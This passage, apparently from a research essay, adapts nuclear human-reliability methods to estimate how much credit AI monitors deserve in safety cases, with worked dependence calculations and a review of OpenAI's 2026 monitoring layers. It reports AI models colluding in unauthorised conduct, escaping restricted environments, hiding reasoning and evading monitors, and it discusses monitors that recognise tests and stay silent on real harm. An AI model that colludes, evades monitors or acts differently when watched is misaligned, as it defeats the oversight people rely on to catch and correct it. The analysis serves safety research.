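The better argument against setting c to zero is that no number of passed tests can rule out a monitor that stays silent on real harm, though a failed test can reveal one. Suppose that c is 0.1, and that half of this is the probability that the monitor stays silent on real harm but recognises tests and behaves normally in them. The other half is the probability that it stays silent on real harm and cannot recognise tests, in which case planted harmful actions would expose it. If the monitor passes, c falls to 0.05/0.95, or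 about 0.053. More tests of the same kind would not lower c further, because a monitor that recognises tests would give the same results as an honest one.

This does not make c large. The split into halves is an assumption, and a developer with evidence that its monitor cannot tell tests from real work could justify a smaller remainder. Replayed records of real misconduct, which OpenAI used, should be harder to recognise as a test than invented examples. But for an untrusted monitor that shares the agent's training, a value of zero is hard to defend after the Hugging Face incident, in which instances of two models from one developer cooperated for days in conduct they often recognised as unauthorised.

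## How much credit an AI monitor deserves in a safety case

A developer usually has to write its safety case before it has good data on how often a monitor misses the agent's own errors. THERP's analysts had the same problem with plant workers, and their solution was to start from a level of dependence and replace it when better evidence arrived. A developer can do this for an AI monitor in six steps:

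1. Measure the basic miss rate, k, on harmful actions that have no connection with the agent, using the alarm threshold the monitor will have in deployment.
2. List what the monitor and the agent share, such as a conversation, weights, a base model, a teacher, a grader, training text, instructions or evidence.
3. Choose a provisional level of dependence from that list and calculate the conditional miss rate.
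4. If the monitor has reviewed enough of the agent's own errors, use its miss rate on those instead.
5. For harm that the agent might do deliberately, add the probability, c, that the monitor would recognise it and stay silent.
6. Report a range, and state the assumptions behind each end of it.

A shared feature matters in the second step only if it could make both models fail on the same action. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for nuclear plants that requires the analyst to group operator actions that could all fail from a single cause, and to write a short narrative of how that would happen. For an AI pair, the narrative might be that one grader trained both models and never penalized deleting files without a backup, so the agent deletes them and the monitor approves. Such a narrative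 also suggests a remedy, in this case a monitor trained with a different grader.

### Provisional levels

The levels in this table are judgements. They draw on the evidence about shared errors and self-review, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Monitor | Provisional level | Highest possible credit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Complete | 1 | The model is lenient about its own actions, by an amount that varies widely |
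| Same model, fresh conversation | High | 2 | The model repeats the errors it makes consistently |
| Another model from the same family | High | 2 | The two may share a base model, graders and training data |
| Another developer's model, overlapping training data | Moderate | 7 | Models from different developers often give the same wrong answers |
| Simple rule that uses separate evidence | Low | 20 | Whoever wrote the rule may share assumptions with whoever set up the agent |

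Rating a review in the same conversation as completely dependent is harsh, because such a review does catch some errors. But the fivefold rise in approvals that Khullar and colleagues measured is consistent with dependence anywhere from slightly below the low level to far above the high one, and Swain and Guttmann advise an analyst who cannot decide between levels to choose the higher. The developer can also easily avoid the rating of complete dependence by moving the review to a fresh conversation.

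High dependence is a compromise rating for a model that checks its own work in a fresh conversation. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 failed to repair 36% of its own faulty programs, a lower failure rate than high dependence implies, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed to repair 70%, a higher rate. A sibling model gets the same rating because the evidence that it is more independent is inconsistent.

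The dependence level for another developer's model is the least certain. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which is high dependence. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. Because the small model makes more errors, this corresponds to an *a* of about 0.14, or moderate dependence, when it checks the leading one. Assuming moderate dependence between two leading models therefore gives the monitor too much credit, unless the developer has measurements to support it.

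A simple rule can be nearly independent of the agent and still deserve little credit, because it covers only part of the problem. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, points out that nobody would need the AI if conventional software could work out the right output in every case. If a limit on payments stops one harmful payment in ten, its k is 0.9, and at low dependence its credit factor is 1.1.

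Within its scope, a rule may deserve much more credit, and Littlewood and Rushby's argument about channels that may be perfect applies there. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests a division of labour for self-driving cars that could also be used for an AI agent. The safety claim depends on a simple emergency brake for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. A second, machine-learning system acts earlier and more gently. For the safety argument, this second system only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake. An AI monitor in the second system's role would need no credit factor for the harms that the rule covers.

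### Two monitors on one agent

Suppose that an agent makes one harmful error in every 1,000 actions, and that two monitors review everything it does. One is from the agent's own family and has a k of 0.05. The other comes from a second developer and has a k of 0.10. With high dependence for the first and moderate for the second, their conditional miss rates are

(1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525

(1 + 6 × 0.10)/7 = 0.229

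and the rate of uncaught errors is

0.001 × 0.525 × 0.229 = 0.00012

or about 1.2 in 10,000 actions. If all three models failed independently, the rate would be 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 in a million. Dependence makes it 24 times higher and cuts the combined credit factor from 200 to 8.3.

The next table gives uncaught errors per million actions for every combination of levels. The rows are levels for the same-family monitor, and the columns are levels for the second developer's monitor.

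| | Zero | Low | Moderate | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 7 | 11 | 28 | 50 |
| Low | 10 | 14 | 22 | 54 | 98 |
| Moderate | 19 | 27 | 42 | 102 | 186 |
| High | 53 | 76 | 120 | 289 | 525 |
| Complete | 100 | 145 | 229 | 550 | 1,000 |

The dependence level assigned to the same-family monitor matters most. A developer who wrongly treated that monitor as independent would report 11 uncaught errors per million instead of 120. The same mistake about the other monitor would give 53. If the provisional levels are too low, however, the other monitor's level matters more. Raising it to high dependence gives 289, while raising the same-family monitor to complete dependence gives 229.

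The basic miss rates matter much less. Halving the first monitor's k reduces the errors that get through only from 120 per million to 117, and halving the second's reduces them to 98. Even if both monitors were perfect on unrelated errors, 71 per million would get through. Replacing the same-family monitor with one that has the same k but only moderate dependence would reduce the number to 42.

Multiplying the two monitors' miss rates follows THERP's rule that each check depends only on the one before it. The second monitor's dependence level therefore has to reflect how often it misses errors that the first monitor missed. Those errors tend to be the hard ones, so a level based only on what the second monitor shares with the agent may be too low.

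Measuring the joint miss rate directly avoids the problem. Suppose human auditors check 40,000 randomly chosen actions and find 40 harmful errors, three of which both monitors missed. The joint miss rate is 7.5%, which means 75 uncaught errors per million actions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 204. The interval is wide, but it includes the estimate of 120 and excludes the estimate of 5 that assumes independence.

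Without such data, the developer could assume dependence one level lower for both monitors in the favourable case and one level higher in the unfavourable case, which gives a range of 27 to 550 per million. If the harmful actions might be deliberate, the developer should report the possibility of silence as a separate scenario, because a monitor's disposition does not change from one action to the next. If c is 0.1 for the same-family monitor, there is a 90% chance that the rate is 120 per million and a 10% chance that it is 229. If both monitors stayed silent, the rate would be 1,000.

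### Lower limits on joint error probabilities

Nuclear analysts also get implausibly small numbers when they multiply several human error probabilities in one accident sequence. In the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (NUREG-1792), Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) recommend a lower limit of 1 in 100,000 on the joint probability. They told Whaley and colleagues that the limit was mainly meant to make sure analysts considered dependence, and that they had not intended it as a hard minimum. An analyst with good grounds for assuming little or no dependence may go lower.

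SPAR-H suggests the same limit for a single error, but for a different reason. Whaley and colleagues note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours. An analyst who estimates an error probability of 1 in 1,000 can ignore this risk, but if the estimate is one in a million, the operator is about as likely to die at the controls as to make the error. Smaller estimates have to include more far-fetched causes. Plenty of time does not necessarily help either, since the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

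Thornsbury and colleagues describe a method that represents the limit as an event in the risk model. The event stands for all the dependencies nobody has analysed, and the analyst connects it to almost every operator action that follows the start of an accident. Adding the event raises every estimate slightly, whereas a cutoff changes only the estimates that fall below it. Littlewood and Rushby's C, for a fault that both channels share, works the same way as the added event.

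They also note that any combination of actions could fail if the operators concentrate on the wrong problem. When an analysis finds no other cause that could make a group of actions fail together, they recommend giving this one a probability of 5 in 100,000 if the operators have more than an hour to recover, and 5 in 10,000 if they have less. The second value is ten times higher because an emergency team would not have time to arrive and correct the operators. In April 2026, independent reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for better documentation of its technical basis.

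In the two-monitor example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would have served its original purpose. The estimate that assumes independence, 5 in a million, falls below the limit, so the developer would have had to consider dependence. Replacing the estimate with the limit would not have been enough, because 10 uncaught errors per million is a twelfth of 120. The limit also suits plants better than agents, because operators rarely face an accident sequence, whereas a widely used agent might take a million actions a day. At that rate, the limit would allow ten uncaught harmful errors daily.

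A lower limit on the combined miss rate of all the monitors would make more sense for AI, because it would not depend on how often the agent acts or errs. A reasonable starting value is 1 in 100, which caps the credit for any number of AI monitors at a factor of 100. When one of Knight and Leveson's programs failed, a second one picked at random also failed 1.8% of the time, even though their programmers had no contact. Language models with overlapping training seem unlikely to do much better. A developer could go below the limit by testing the monitors on about 300 of the agent's own errors and showing that at least one monitor caught each error, which would give 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below about 1 in 100.

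One argument against any fixed limit is that developers might report it by default, which would hide the difference between good and bad monitoring. Another is that it would seldom matter to a developer who had chosen the dependence levels honestly. It would raise only the three lowest figures in the table above, all of which assume zero dependence for at least one monitor, so its main use would be to catch that assumption.

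Some shared causes are unrelated to what the models have learned. If both monitors read the same log and an action is missing from it, both will miss the action. Removing such causes is better than allowing for them with a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room denies every request for model output if it becomes unavailable, so its failure stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

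### OpenAI's monitors in 2026

Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported in March that OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its highest reasoning effort, to monitor its internal coding agents. This is a same-family monitor, so the provisional scale gives it high dependence and a credit factor of at most 2 until someone measures its performance on the agents' own errors.

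By August OpenAI had added activation classifiers, which check the agent's internal activity for signs of trouble as it produces each piece of text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) estimated that the monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

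NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how the layers worked together in October. If a classifier flags activity, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also flags it, an investigating agent examines the wider context and can run code to test the evidence. Training runs for the leading models and internal use of the coding product Codex go straight to the reviewer.

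Layers arranged like this do not multiply credit as the two monitors in the example do. A harmful action normally leads to an alarm only if every layer flags it. If each of three layers independently misses 10% of harmful actions, the chain misses

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

whereas three monitors that could each raise the alarm alone would miss 0.001. The later layers mainly remove false alarms, which the first layer produces in large numbers because OpenAI sets it to catch as much as possible. Dependence between the layers actually helps here, because every layer has to succeed. If they all missed the same 10%, the chain would miss only 10%.

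The classifiers may also be good at detecting deliberate rule-breaking and poor at detecting mistakes. When an agent breaks a rule deliberately, its internal activity may show this even if its written reasoning does not, whereas when it misreads an instruction, there may be nothing unusual to detect. This is an inference from how such classifiers work, but it suggests grading them separately on the two kinds of failure.

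OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the classifiers to further review, which is a good way to estimate how much harmful activity they miss. The estimate will be too low if the reviewer tends to miss the same things. Suppose the classifiers let 1,000 harmful actions through, so the sample contains about 50. A reviewer that misses half of these finds 25, and the developer concludes that there were 500. Human auditors could correct the figure by checking part of the sample.

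OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, calls alignment the main safeguard against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. The company now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. The overview does not name the monitoring model or discuss what it shares with Astra. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

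That finding makes it harder to interpret a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's harmful actions but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models took the same number of harmful actions. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it found the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, so the improvement may well be real. But the flag counts can't establish this unless the monitor missed the same share of each model's harmful actions.

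OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists OpenAI's recommendations for monitoring, which include live monitors that catch as many harmful actions as possible, records that nobody can alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI also recommends keeping the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models.

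By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its layers of protection "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Dependence here means reliance, and a single weakness can still defeat every safeguard even if a developer relies on four instead of one. Some of OpenAI's layers do differ in kind, since cutting a research cluster off from the internet does not require a model to recognise harm.

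OpenAI's best evidence comes from real incidents. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the upgraded system, in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. But OpenAI had upgraded the system after that attack and knew what to look for. An incident in September is more convincing because the monitors were running at the time. Within 15 minutes, they flagged a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. But one success is not enough to estimate a miss rate, and the record would not include incidents that every monitor missed.

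Outside evaluators may learn more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, but objects that they will get less access than the company's chief executive had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against the company's intentions and whether the reasoning behind this behavior would be detectable. The first question is relevant to c, and the second to the ordinary miss rate for deliberate harm.

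### What planted errors can measure

An AI developer can plant thousands of errors, count how many a monitor catches, and repeat the test with one thing changed, such as the conversation or the base model. Swain and Guttmann could not do this with human checkers in a working plant. With 2,000 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. For a routine check with a checklist, Swain and Guttmann estimated a miss rate of 10%, with an upper bound of 50%.

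The strongest argument that THERP's scale could work better for AI models than for people is that a developer can run the monitor and the model it checks on as many cases as it likes. Bloomfield and Rushby write that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show a benefit in a particular case or say how large it is. Such a developer is better placed than most engineers to show and measure that benefit.

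But planted errors usually measure only k, and they may differ in kind from the agent's own errors. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of conspicuous harmful actions and 40% of ordinary-looking ones. If 80% of the planted errors are conspicuous, the monitor misses 9.6% of them and seems to deserve a credit factor of about 10. If only 20% of the agent's real errors are conspicuous, the monitor misses 32.4% of those, and the credit factor is 3.1.

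A developer who knows the real mix can correct for this by weighting the test results, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. That was sensible, but tests built this way are always based on the failures of an earlier model.

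To make planted errors more realistic, a developer can use hidden instructions to make the agent itself misbehave, as Khullar and colleagues did, or collect mistakes that earlier versions of the agent made unprompted. The developer should be careful about having another AI model write the errors, because a model that shares the monitor's training may be unable to invent an error that the monitor would fail to recognise. The test would then leave out the shared blind spots it was supposed to find.

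Frequent updates are the other main difficulty. Adelard warns that test results apply only to the version tested. Changing an AI model's training data or process alters its behaviour unpredictably, even in areas that seem unrelated to the change, so developers should expect each update to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. If a developer updates an agent and each of its two monitors every three months, the combination changes 12 times a year. The audit in the earlier example had to cover 40,000 actions to find 40 errors, and few developers could repeat that every month.

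The developer can easily rerun the planted errors after each update to keep k current. A conditional miss rate from an earlier version is weaker evidence, particularly if the update gave the two models something new in common, for example by training the monitor on the agent's output. In that case the developer should return to the provisional level until it has collected enough of the new agent's errors.
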